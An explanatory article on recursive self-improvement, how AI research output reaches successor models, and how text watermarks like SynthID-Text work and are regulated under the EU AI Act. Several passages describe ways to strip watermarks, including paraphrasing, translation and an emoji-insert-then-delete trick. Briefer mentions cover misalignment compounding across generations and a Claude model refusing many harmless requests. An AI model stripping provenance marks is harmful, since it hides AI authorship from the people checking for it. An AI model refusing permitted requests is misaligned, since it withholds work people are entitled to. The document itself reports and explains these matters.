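# Watermarked AI output and recursive self-improvement: what marking does to AI research and training

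## How AI systems help to build their successors

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. In 2026, part of this process is routine at the leading AI companies. Language models write code, run experiments, produce training data and review results, while people choose the goals. A model built with the help of an earlier model's work or text is that model's successor.

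Since August 2026, some of this output has carried a mark, because EU law now requires providers to mark what their models generate in a machine-readable form. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded with a text watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that someone with a secret key can detect. Whether such marks affect the next model depends on how an earlier model's output reaches it.

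### From Good's argument to the present loop

The mathematician I. J. Good described this idea in 1965, long before the technology existed. He reasoned that a machine that beat people at every intellectual task would also beat them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than any person could, and that machine could design a better one again. Good called the outcome an intelligence explosion.

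The argument leaves open how much better each machine would be. *When AI Builds Itself*, a post on the software engineer's blog engineering87, treats the loop as a sequence of gains in capability from one generation to the next. If every gain is half the one before, the total can never exceed twice the first gain, and progress levels off. If the gains never shrink, the total grows without limit. The post calls this second case an explosion, but equal gains at equal intervals produce steady growth. An explosion needs gains that rise, or generations that arrive faster and faster.

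Nobody can settle from first principles which case holds, but engineering87 gives a reason to expect shrinking gains, because research needs both thinking and computing power. Cheap AI labour can keep speeding up research if extra thinking can make up for scarce hardware. But if every promising idea needs a large experiment before anyone can trust it, hardware will limit the speed of research however little AI labour costs.

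Some writers define recursive self-improvement narrowly. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of the company's own progress, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark define it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and add, "We are not there yet." They describe a partial, human-directed form inside Anthropic. An engineer can give Claude a loosely specified problem and let it choose the method, but people still decide which problems are worth the effort.

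### How a language model writes and learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Almost all the probability is on a single token after "The capital of France is", while it is spread over hundreds after "What I like about France is".

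Because of sampling, the same question can produce many different answers. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who devised an early watermarking scheme at OpenAI in 2022, describes nearly every output as a draw from a "cloud of exponentially many possibilities", all about equally good. A watermark works within this range of possible answers.

Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers from which it computes its probabilities. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text, and each error shifts the weights so that the actual token becomes more probable. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples that the developers chose. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the tokens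 in high-scoring attempts more probable. The verifier may be a software test, a proof checker, another model or a person. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one.

### Four routes from one model to the next

Suppose an engineer asks a model why a training program keeps running out of memory. The model replies with two paragraphs of explanation and a twenty-line function that fixes the problem. That answer can reach a successor model in four ways.

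Route 1 is public text collected from the web. The engineer pastes the answer into a forum. Months later an AI company's crawler copies the page, it passes the company's filters, and it joins the pretraining data of a new model. That model learns to predict the answer's tokens just as it would those of a human's post. Nobody intended the transfer, and the company may not know that a model, possibly a competitor's, wrote the page. A single page has almost no influence among trillions of tokens, so this route passes on a large amount of anything only when very many pages share it.

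Route 2 is deliberately made synthetic data, including distillation. A developer puts thousands of programming questions to the first model, stores each one, including the question about memory, with its answer, discards the answers that fail a check and trains a new model on the rest. The developer chooses the source, the questions and the amount of data. All the examples can come from one model, so its usual phrasing may make up a large part of the new model's fine-tuning data. A rival company can do the same with answers it buys through the public service, with or without permission.

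On route 3, the model learns from its own scored attempts through reinforcement learning. The training system gives it the memory problem and collects, say, sixteen attempts. A test runs each function and measures the memory it uses. The answer with the working function passes, and the update makes its tokens more probable the next time a similar problem comes up. The successor here is the next version of the same model. The test does not evaluate the prose, but the update applies to whichever tokens the training method includes, and these can be in the explanation as well as the code.

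Route 4 is research work. The engineer reads the function, approves it and merges it into the company's training software. The next model then trains with fewer crashes, or on larger batches of data, even though the function is never in its training text. The effect on the successor depends on whether the work was right. If the function silently drops one example in a thousand, that error still harms the successor's training.

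Route 4 covers far more than code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the first of the company's two reports with that title, sorted the work of its AI agents using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI. The scheme divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analysing the results, and communicating them. Agent use grew in every category between January and August 2026, though high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

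The routes can overlap. An agent that writes the filter for a web crawl is doing route 4 work, but the filter determines which pages pass along route 1. Similarly, a test that an agent writes for reinforcement learning determines which attempts succeed on route 3. If the engineer's company publishes its training software, the function that travelled by route 4 can return years later as web text. The distinction still matters for marking. On routes 1 to 3, the successor's weights change in response to the earlier model's own tokens, so a pattern in the wording could affect them, whereas route 4 carries only the consequences of the work.

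### How far the loop has gone

Companies have published most about the fourth route. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

These figures are a crude measure of output because they count lines. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. When the company polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its then-newest model as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and it cites research by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, showing that developers can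 overrate how much AI helps them.

According to OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That figure is for October, without human intervention, and is up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That article also notes that the mix of tasks changed over the same months, so the rise may partly reflect researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success also varies widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79% success rate on those checks but a 75% failure rate on complex inference coding, the writing of software that runs a finished model.

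A completed task is better evidence than a line of code, but it is still a measure of output. Other figures from OpenAI measure only inputs. The company reported in September that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. By October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Both figures include work that agents do on bad ideas.

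Anthropic has also tried to estimate the share of research that AI carries out, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how the index works. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate instance of Claude graded each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. None of the work reached full autonomy. The index depends partly on Claude's assessment of its own role, and even a perfect measure of who does the work would not show how much faster the work goes.

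Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. These gains are real, but they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading them as a speed-up of actual training.

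A model's ability to choose the next research step is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path, showed models only the work up to that point, and had another Claude compare each model's proposed next step with the researcher's. Mythos Preview won 64% of the comparisons, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. This shows progress between models, but it is poor evidence that they have better research judgement than people, because the moments were picked for the researcher's bad choices. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

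#### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains much of the gap between output and acceleration. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a researcher spends half the day coding and that coding becomes eight times faster, their overall pace increases by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double it. Anthropic has already seen this effect, as human code review became a bottleneck when Claude wrote more code.

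A discussion under a post by METR's Thomas Kwa points out that if coding fills half the day and every piece of code needs its fixed share of other work, engineers could at most double the amount of code they produce, even if coding took no time. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much. Perhaps coding used to fill far more than half their day. Otherwise, each line must now need less other work from them, either because Claude does some of the thinking as well or because many of the extra lines matter less. One participant in the discussion described something like the latter, saying that teams can test more product ideas, but "we find good ones about as often as before".

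METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring acceleration. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, interviewed its researchers and examined internal data. They compared how fast the company's models had improved on a combined index of benchmarks before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would be about 0.7 of the additional 0.9 on the central estimate.

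Unlike lines of code, this evidence concerns how fast the product improves. It is also fragile, because METR ran no controlled experiment, the index covers well-specified tasks, and the share due to AI is an informed guess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also raises the wider problem that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

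Readers of the same evidence disagree sharply about what comes next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottleneck and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The business scholar Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, found both "some marketing" and sincere belief in Anthropic's earlier account. METR's estimate is enough to answer the narrower question of whether a loop exists at all. Models probably speed up the development of their successors at one leading company, by a factor much closer to two than eight.

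AI systems that help to build their successors can pass on faults as well as speed up the work. According to The Rundown AI, researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for its November report complained of "AI slop" and of the agents' poor research judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. A fault in one piece of research can also spread to others. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Someone caught that error within days. Anthropic raises the graver possibility that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors.

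### Would the marks build up?

After Anthropic announced Claude's watermark, a reader who signs as Oleg S asked in comment 33 under Aaronson's post how watermarks in training data would interact with the next generation's output and with that generation's own watermarks. Oleg S also asked whether there might be "some runaway artifact accumulation". Aaronson answered several other readers in the thread but not this one.

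The worry is that marks in training data could build up from one model to the next, though they could also fade. Claude's watermark favours some word combinations over others. A model that trains on enough of the resulting text, by route 1 or route 2, might become slightly more likely to use the same combinations. Its provider would then add a fresh watermark to its output, and a third model would train on text that carried both. Model collapse, the loss of accuracy or variety that can follow when models train over generations on earlier models' output, is a partial precedent. But a pattern that one model picks up need not grow in the next, because human text, other companies' text and a change of key could each dilute it.

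## How a text watermark is written and detected

Whether marks can build up from one model to the next depends on how a watermark affects word choice. The model computes its probabilities for the next token as usual. The watermark acts only when the sampler picks a token, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Aaronson called it "a sort of wrapper over the neural net" in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the November 2022 talk that first made such a scheme public.

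Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "grey" or "overcast" would fit next, so the model normally picks one using a random number. A watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the last few words. The new number looks just as random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers for a text and check whether its words match them more often than chance would explain.

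Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, divide this kind of text watermark into three parts. The first uses a hash function to turn the key and the preceding tokens into a number called the seed. A hash function always gives the same output for the same input, but an unrelated output if the input changes at all. The second part is a sampling rule that uses the seed to choose the next token. The third is a score that measures how well the tokens of a finished text match their seeds. The detector needs only the text and the key, not the prompt or the model's probabilities, because it can recompute each seed from the key and the tokens in the text.

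### The green list

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) randomly divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, say half and half, before generating each token. The key and the preceding token determine the seed for the division, so "grey" may be green after "and" but red after "very".

In the strict version of the scheme, the sampler may pick only green tokens. A person who does not know the lists will pick a green token about half the time, so sixteen in a row would occur by chance about once in 65,000 tries. But the strict rule damages the text. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but with half of all keys the sampler could not pick it.

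The practical version, the soft watermark, makes green tokens more likely but still allows red ones. A language model produces a raw score, or logit, for each token and then converts the logits into probabilities. The soft watermark adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token before the conversion. This multiplies each green token's probability, relative to that of any red token, by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ = 2. The effect is mostly limited to places where the model has a real choice between tokens. If "grey" is green, "overcast" is red and each started at 0.5, "grey" rises to 0.88. A red "Obama" that started at 0.99 falls only to 0.93, even if every alternative is green.

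To check a text, the detector works out which list each token was on and counts the green ones. If T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the green share of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

This is the distance between the count and its expected value, in standard deviations. Take a text of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green. An unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. Suppose the detector finds 130. Then

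z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2.

If the scores of unmarked texts follow a bell curve, about 1.1 in 100,000 will score this high or higher by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. The text with 130 green tokens would be flagged.

These false-positive rates are slightly too low because the bell curve only approximates the count. An exact calculation for 130 or more heads in 200 fair coin tosses gives about 1 in 75,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also notes that the z-score produces more false positives than its formula predicts. Repetition can cause a larger error. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written biography that repeats the name fifty times gains fifty green tokens from a single random assignment. Detectors can avoid this by counting each such pair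 only once.

The false-positive rate, which is the chance that an unmarked text scores this high, is easily mistaken for the chance that a text with this score is unmarked. If only 1 in 100,000 of the texts someone checks carries the watermark, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 90,000 will be wrong in about half the cases it flags.

### Aaronson's Gumbel scheme

Unlike the green list, Aaronson's scheme leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and alters only the source of randomness. Aaronson never published a paper on it, but *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, sets out the mathematics.

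The key and the last few tokens give every token in the vocabulary its own pseudorandom number R between 0 and 1. The sampler then picks the token with the largest value of

R^(1/p),

where p is the probability that the model assigned to that token. When two tokens are equally likely, the one with the higher R wins. When they are not, the less likely token needs a much higher R. Suppose "grey" has probability 0.8 and R = 0.6, which gives it a value of 0.53. "Overcast", with probability 0.2, loses if its R is 0.8, because 0.8⁵ is only 0.33. It wins if its R is 0.9, because 0.9⁵ is 0.59.

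Over all possible keys, this rule picks each token with exactly its original probability, p. Each token can be compared to a bus line whose buses come at random, at an average rate of p per minute. The quantity −ln(R)/p behaves like the wait for that line's next bus, so the token with the largest R^(1/p) has the shortest wait. The chance that a given line's bus comes first is its rate divided by the total rate of all the lines. The rates add up to 1, so that chance is p.

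The detector computes R again for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R), which is large when R is close to 1. In unmarked text, this quantity averages 1 per token and the total follows a known distribution, so the false-positive rate can be calculated exactly, without a normal approximation. The total is higher in watermarked text because the sampler favored tokens with a high R. For example, if two tokens were equally likely, the chosen one adds 1.5 on average.

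The watermark can be detected without the prompt. The model's probabilities affect which token is chosen, but the score depends only on R, which is computed from just the key and the tokens. When a reader of Aaronson's blog objected that nobody can reconstruct the probabilities without the prompt, Aaronson replied that this was "the main technical problem that my scheme solved". OpenAI built a working prototype but decided against using it, mainly because it worried that customers would leave for a competitor without a watermark.

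The scheme's main weakness is that it removes all randomness from the choice of words. With one key, the same prompt always produces the same answer, so a user who asks for another version gets the first one again. A response can also fall into a loop, because the same few words lead to the same next word each time they recur. Sander and colleagues restore some variety by switching at random between two keys.

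### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, keeps some genuine randomness by running a knockout tournament between candidate tokens. Google uses it to mark Gemini's text, and Anthropic describes Claude's watermark as a version of it.

The seed comes from the key and, in the published experiments, the last four tokens. A series of functions uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament. The sampler draws candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, and the same token may come up more than once. It pairs the candidates at random, and in each pair the one with the higher score for that round advances. Ties are broken at random. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

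Suppose the sampler runs a single round with two candidates, and "grey" and "overcast" each have probability 0.5. If the key scores "grey" higher, "grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so its probability is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. If the key scores "overcast" higher, "grey" wins only when both candidates are "grey", so its probability is 0.5² = 0.25. Half of all keys give the two words equal scores, which leaves the probability at 0.5. Averaged over all keys, the probability of "grey" is 0.5, the same as without the watermark.

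Further rounds strengthen the preference. If the first round raised "grey" to 0.75, a second round that also favours it raises it to 0.94, while a second round that favours "overcast" lowers it to 0.56. Each round leaves less randomness in the choice, so later rounds add less. Dathathri and colleagues generally used thirty rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion candidates for each token, but software can calculate the resulting probabilities directly.

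The simplest detector looks up every token's scores and averages them. Unmarked text averages 0.5. With one round and an even choice between two words, watermarked text averages 0.625. Google's detector reports "watermarked", "unwatermarked" or "uncertain". Dathathri and colleagues also trained a statistical model to weigh the scores, and it detects more watermarked text than the plain mean does. Sander and colleagues object that such a detector has no guaranteed false-positive rate, and they found that it performed much worse on kinds of text it had not been trained on.

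### What "non-distortionary" covers

A watermark is distortionary if it changes the model's output probabilities even when averaged over keys, and non-distortionary otherwise. The green list is distortionary, while Aaronson's scheme is non-distortionary. The tournament can be either, depending on how many candidates are in each match.

With two candidates in each match, a word's average probability stays the same. If "grey" has probability p, it wins with probability 1 − (1 − p)² when the key favours it and p² when the key favours the other word, and these average exactly p. For p = 0.8, the two values are 0.96 and 0.64. With three candidates, they would be 0.992 and 0.512, which average 0.752, so the rarer word would appear too often, but the larger matches leave a stronger signal. Anthropic says that its watermark changes only the source of randomness, which fits the two-candidate form,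 but *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that the company has not disclosed the configuration.

Even if a watermark leaves the probabilities for each token unchanged when averaged over keys, it can still change the probabilities of whole responses. If the same four tokens appear twice, they produce the same seed, so the watermark favors the same next tokens and the text can start to repeat itself. SynthID-Text avoids this by turning the watermark off whenever the last four tokens have already been used as a seed in that response. With this rule, the probability of any single response, averaged over keys, is the same as without the watermark.

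The guarantee still does not cover many responses generated under one key. Suppose a provider's key favours "grey" after "today was cold and", and a thousand users receive a sentence with those words. With a one-round tournament, about 750 of them will read "grey" and 250 "overcast". Another key might have produced the reverse, and the expected split over all possible keys is 500 to 500. But the provider used only one key, so the thousand responses share its bias toward "grey".

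*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detectable watermark can preserve the model's probabilities over many responses when the key is reused. A detector can recognise marked text only if the key shifts some of the model's choices, and reusing the key repeats the same shift. In the paper's experiments, the non-distortionary schemes showed no significant change in quality with one response per prompt. But with a hundred responses to each of a thousand prompts, the average for each prompt drifted about six times as much under Aaronson's scheme as it did between two unmarked runs.

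Using a fresh key for every response would avoid the problem but make detection much less reliable, because the detector would have to try every key. At a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 per key, trying a thousand keys would wrongly flag about 3% of unmarked texts. A provider can correct for this by raising the threshold, but it then misses more of its own short texts. Using a few keys is a compromise that reduces the shared preference without removing it.

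There is some evidence of such a fixed preference in Claude. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 thousands of times to write a forty-digit number followed by one of four fruits. The number had nine versions, which differed only in the last digit. The probability of one fruit varied by 0.57 between versions, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 on two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. This evidence is inconclusive, because Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than others, and the probability varied by 0.59 in a similar test of an open model with no watermark. But after Anthropic added the watermark to the two comparison models, the probability varied as much on one of them as it had on Fable, with no refusals.

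The single-response guarantee is the relevant one for someone reading one answer, but a training set built from a provider's output can contain millions of responses marked with the same key.

### Why the signal grows with length and entropy

Entropy measures how much choice a model has about the next token. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit. If one token has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Entropy is close to zero after "2 + 2 =", and a watermark cannot leave a trace there if it cannot change the token.

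With Aaronson's score, the strength of the watermark signal depends on both the entropy and the length of the text. For example, suppose a watermarked text has 200 tokens, and the model chose between two equally likely words for half of them and had no choice about the rest. The 100 free tokens add an average of 1.5 each and the 100 forced ones add an average of 1 each, for an expected total of 250. An unmarked text would average 200, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the watermarked text scores about 3.5 standard deviations higher. If the text is four times as long, the excess grows fourfold but the standard deviation only doubles, so the gap becomes about 7 standard deviations.

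Now suppose only 20 of the 200 tokens were free. The expected total would be 210, less than one standard deviation above that of an unmarked text. A text of this kind would need about 5,000 tokens to give as clear a signal as the first 200. Sander and colleagues recover part of the lost signal by using a second model to estimate the entropy at each position and giving the freer choices more weight.

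Prose usually has plenty of entropy, while quotations, exact facts and set formats have little. People disagree about how much code has. Aaronson expects most code to have enough, since programmers can name variables as they like and write either a + b or b + a. A commenter replied that language models copy the conventions of the code around them, and that automatic formatters remove any remaining freedom in the layout. Anthropic is closer to the commenter's view, saying that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text and that comments in the code are one place where it can act. Nemecek and colleagues found detection barely better than chance on short programs from two open models.

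Entropy also depends on the model. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback can narrow their choices further. If this trend continues, the same watermark will leave a weaker signal in the text of each new generation of models.

### What editing does to the signal

Changing a word affects that word's score and the scores of the tokens after it. The original word helped set the seeds for those tokens, so the detector computes the wrong seeds for them and gets scores no better than chance.

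The earlier text has 130 green tokens out of 200, 30 more than expected. If an editor replaces 20 words scattered through it and each seed depends on one preceding token, the edits reduce about 40 scores to chance. The expected excess falls from 30 to 24, and the z-score drops from 4.2 to 3.4, just below the threshold. If each seed depends on four preceding tokens, the same edits affect about 100 scores and z falls to 2.1. A watermark that uses a short window of preceding tokens therefore survives editing better, but a long window is harder for an outsider to reverse-engineer because there are far more combinations of words to study. The same long window also recurs less often in a text.

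A long text can remain detectable after light editing. A text of 2,000 tokens with the same share of green tokens starts at a z-score of about 13. If an editor changes one word in ten and each seed depends on four tokens, z is still close to 7. An editor without the key cannot see which words carry the signal, so, as the machine-learning researcher Raschka points out, removing the watermark by hand would require changing words in many places, possibly for the worse. Pasting a marked paragraph into a long human-written document leaves its tokens intact but makes the signal hard to detect among the many unmarked tokens, unless the detector searches the document section by section.

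Paraphrasing by another model is far more damaging, because that model chooses nearly every word again without the key. Only phrases that it copies whole keep their scores. Translation replaces all the tokens, which removes the original mark, though a translation by Claude carries a new one because Claude chose every word of it. A user can also defeat the watermark without rewriting the text, by asking the model to put an emoji after every word and then deleting the emojis. This works because the seeds depended on the emojis, which are missing from the text the detector checks.

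Better schemes may make removal harder, for example by tying the mark to the meaning of a passage instead of its exact words. But according to a theorem that Nemecek and colleagues cite, anyone who can judge a text's quality and keep producing acceptable rewrites can eventually remove any watermark that preserves quality. Commenters on Aaronson's blog questioned the theorem's assumption that a series of small changes can turn one good version of a text into any other without passing through bad ones.

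## Which AI outputs are marked before they reach a training run

A watermark can reach a successor model's training data only if someone switched it on when the earlier model wrote the text. EU law now largely determines whether that happens for AI products on sale in Europe, but it requires very little for text that an AI company generates to train its own models. No leading company appears to have said publicly whether it watermarks such text.

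### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to put a machine-readable mark on the output and give people a way to detect it. A provider is any organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name, wherever it is based. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model becomes the provider of that chatbot, though it can rely on a watermark that the model's maker supplies. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that businesses that only use a marked product do not have to add their own watermark. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

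Providers have to meet this duty only as far as is technically feasible, so the legal scholar Lilian Edwards doubts that a freely available tool for stripping Claude's watermark puts Anthropic in breach (*Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, 2026).

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply. Providers do not have to mark anything their systems generated before August. The law therefore does not cover the years of AI text already on the web, which will stay in training sets as long as developers keep using old crawls.

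The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which the Commission published in June 2026, turns the duty into practical steps. It is voluntary, and about 190 organisations have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies that follow the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while those that have not signed must show by other means that their marking is adequate. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must use at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as a watermark and metadata, the information stored in a file alongside its content. The watermark is the layer that matters for training data. Edwards notes that copying text into a plain text editor or an email discards all the file's metadata, and a crawler that keeps only the words of a page would lose it too.

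The exemptions matter more to AI research than the rule itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) start from the purpose of Article 50(2), which is to help people tell AI-generated content from other content. Providers therefore need not mark output that nobody is meant to read, check or act on. The Commission lists several kinds of exempt output:

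- source code, including comments that form part of it, and configuration files
- single words, data labels and other very short outputs
- messages that one AI agent sends to another without any person seeing them
- a model's intermediate reasoning
- light editing, such as grammar correction, and translation

Summaries and substantial rewrites do need a mark.

Under these rules, a single answer can be partly exempt from marking. In the model's answer to the engineer's memory problem, the function is source code, so the provider doesn't have to mark it or the comments inside it. The law firm William Fry thinks separate explanations and documentation count as ordinary text, in which case the paragraphs around the function would need a mark. The firm warns that the exact boundary is uncertain.

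### Output that never leaves the laboratory

Much of what enters a training run comes from inside the company doing the training. Whether the company must mark it depends on which model generated it and who reads it.

The clearest case is reinforcement learning on an unreleased model. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development work on an AI model before it goes on the market. If such a model makes sixteen attempts at the memory problem and a test scores them, the company does not have to mark the attempts. The exclusion does not cover tests under real-world conditions, and it ends when the company releases the system. Article 2(6) also exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, but this does not cover a model that the company also sells.

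Synthetic data is harder to classify when a model already on the market generates it for an unreleased successor, because Article 2(8) does not clearly cover that combination. The exemption for machine-to-machine output fits better, at least if software generates the examples, filters them and passes them straight to the training program. But the Commission limits that exemption to output that reaches no human. Read literally, that limit could exclude the data if a researcher looks through a few hundred examples to check their quality.

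The Commission also exempts output that stays in a closed loop during product development, but not the final product. A training set arguably qualifies, since it is used to make the finished model. However, the Commission's examples are film, animation, games and advertising, and none of these passages mentions synthetic training data.

People do read the reports that AI agents write for researchers, and internal use does not by itself put a system outside the Act. The Commission counts an organisation as a provider if it builds a system and puts it into service in the EU purely for its own use. It waives marking for internal output only if the output is strictly technical, a limited group of professionals will see it, and the company has safeguards to keep it inside. An agent's report on a failed experiment could meet these conditions. But the waiver excludes public and consumer-facing systems,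 so if a researcher asks the company's ordinary chatbot about the same experiment, the waiver may not cover the answer.

The Act's territorial limits remove much of the remaining doubt for American companies. The Act applies to a provider outside the EU if it offers the system there or if people in the EU use the output. A model that runs only in California for researchers there meets neither condition.

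A laboratory probably has no duty to mark text that it generates only to train its own models. The most doubtful case is prose that a released product writes for staff in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

A company could still mark such text by choice, since whoever runs the sampler decides whether to apply the watermark. Anthropic does not say on either of its two public pages about Claude's watermark whether the samples it draws for its own training carry the mark. In the support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company says it applies the watermark "at the model level", so the mark is present whichever Claude product the text comes from. That statement is about products and does not settle what happens when Anthropic's training software draws samples directly. Google and OpenAI do not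 appear to have addressed the question either.

Laboratories have a practical reason to leave the watermark out of reinforcement learning. Attempts at the same problem are useful because they differ, and watermarking them with a shared key would make them more alike. This is an inference from how the watermark works, not evidence of what any laboratory does.

Training on users' conversations would be an exception. If a company trains on replies that its public product has already given, those replies keep any mark they had when users received them.

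### Who marks text in December 2026

Anthropic has the widest published coverage. Its support page lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks, from the new Fable 5.2 back to Opus 3. The watermark applies worldwide in Claude's apps, in the coding tool Claude Code, in the API that developers use to connect their own software to Claude, and when customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Users cannot turn it off. Anthropic says it marks text globally because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It says it is still evaluating other approaches, so the coverage could shrink. Anthropic offers the detector in private preview to regulators, journalists, independent researchers and similar groups, and to some business customers that must check their own output.

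Anthropic's practice goes further than the law in places. It marks translations and some code, although the Commission exempts both.

On six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if the user changes the temperature or two related settings. Temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours the most likely tokens. Developers often raise it to make synthetic data more varied, so the watermark may be less reliable in text these models generate for training. Anthropic also says the watermark covers all text from supported models, but does not specify whether this includes the reasoning a model writes before its answer. That reasoning can be valuable for distillation, and EU law does not require a mark on it.

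Google has marked text for longer, using SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, according to Nemecek and colleagues. Gemini is therefore probably the source of most of the older watermarked text on the web. Their description doesn't show whether text that developers buy through Google's API is also marked.

OpenAI's marking is much narrower. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations and sets out a phased approach. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that OpenAI applies its system, textGrain, to eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU, and that API customers anywhere can opt in. Rijo (2026) wrote on 6 October, in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, that the API option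 was already open and that marking in the EU would begin within weeks.

Three weeks earlier, Bergmann (2026) had predicted in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* that most providers would probably follow Anthropic and mark text worldwide. But a user in Ohio who asks Claude and ChatGPT the same question gets a watermark only from Claude. The difference is greatest for synthetic data. A developer who buys a million answers through Claude's API receives watermarked text, but the same order from OpenAI arrives unmarked unless the developer asks for the watermark, which someone buying training data has little reason to do.

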